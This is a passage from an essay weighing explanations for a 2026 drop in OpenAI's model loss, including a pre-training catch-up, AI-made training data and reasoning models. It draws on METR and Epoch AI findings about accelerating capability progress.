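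The contrast is partly due to how little happened earlier. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) reports that GPT-5.2 came out almost three years after GPT-4 and was hardly better at prediction. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the forum user gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years, then fixed its problems and applied two years of ordinary human research all at once, with more computing power. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 in much the same way. On this account, the average over the whole four years, about 0.05 a year or roughly twice the old rate, is a better guide to the underlying pace.

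The measurement has some weaknesses too. The sample of code is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact. A better score on code needn't mean that a model has learned more chemistry. OpenAI's change to how it splits text into tokens wouldn't explain a drop in 2026, because it came with GPT-4o in 2024.

No published evidence is enough to estimate what share of the drop is due to AI-made data. OpenAI hasn't said how much of it went into these models. Patel and Han's two-thirds figure is for data of all kinds except synthetic data, and it comes from small models. The drop began in February, so the models that started it can't have learned from the proofs that made automated research famous, which came in September and later. Rephrased web pages, AI-written code or agents that helped with the research could have contributed, but the catch-up explanation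 doesn't require any of them. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that Pachocki expects a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms as early as 2027, partly thanks to AI. Those breakthroughs wouldn't require AI to make any data.

Loss could also miss much of the effect of research data. Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, where a developer would use tasks produced by research. Lorica gives the example of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a general capability scale. Ivanov found in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* that among models anyone can download, capability at a fixed loss still rose over time, about half as fast as it did among the best of these models.

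Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) also reports that two capability indexes show no break like the one in OpenAI's loss, and that METR's researchers are trying to explain why. METR did find that Anthropic's models had progressed 1.9 times as fast since October 2025. It thinks AI probably drove much of this acceleration but has no decisive evidence, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). The blogger nostalgebraist suggests a simpler cause in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed when it introduced reasoning models in 2024, and Anthropic may have got the same boost a year later.

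Epoch AI also links an earlier acceleration to reasoning models. It appeared on three of Epoch's four measures, but not on the fourth, which allows models only five attempts and no outside tools. Developers train reasoning models largely on the models' own scored attempts, so the acceleration may be the best evidence that AI-made data has already sped up progress. But people wrote many of the tasks, and developers began letting models think for longer at about the same time, so it is hard to say how much of the acceleration came from the data.
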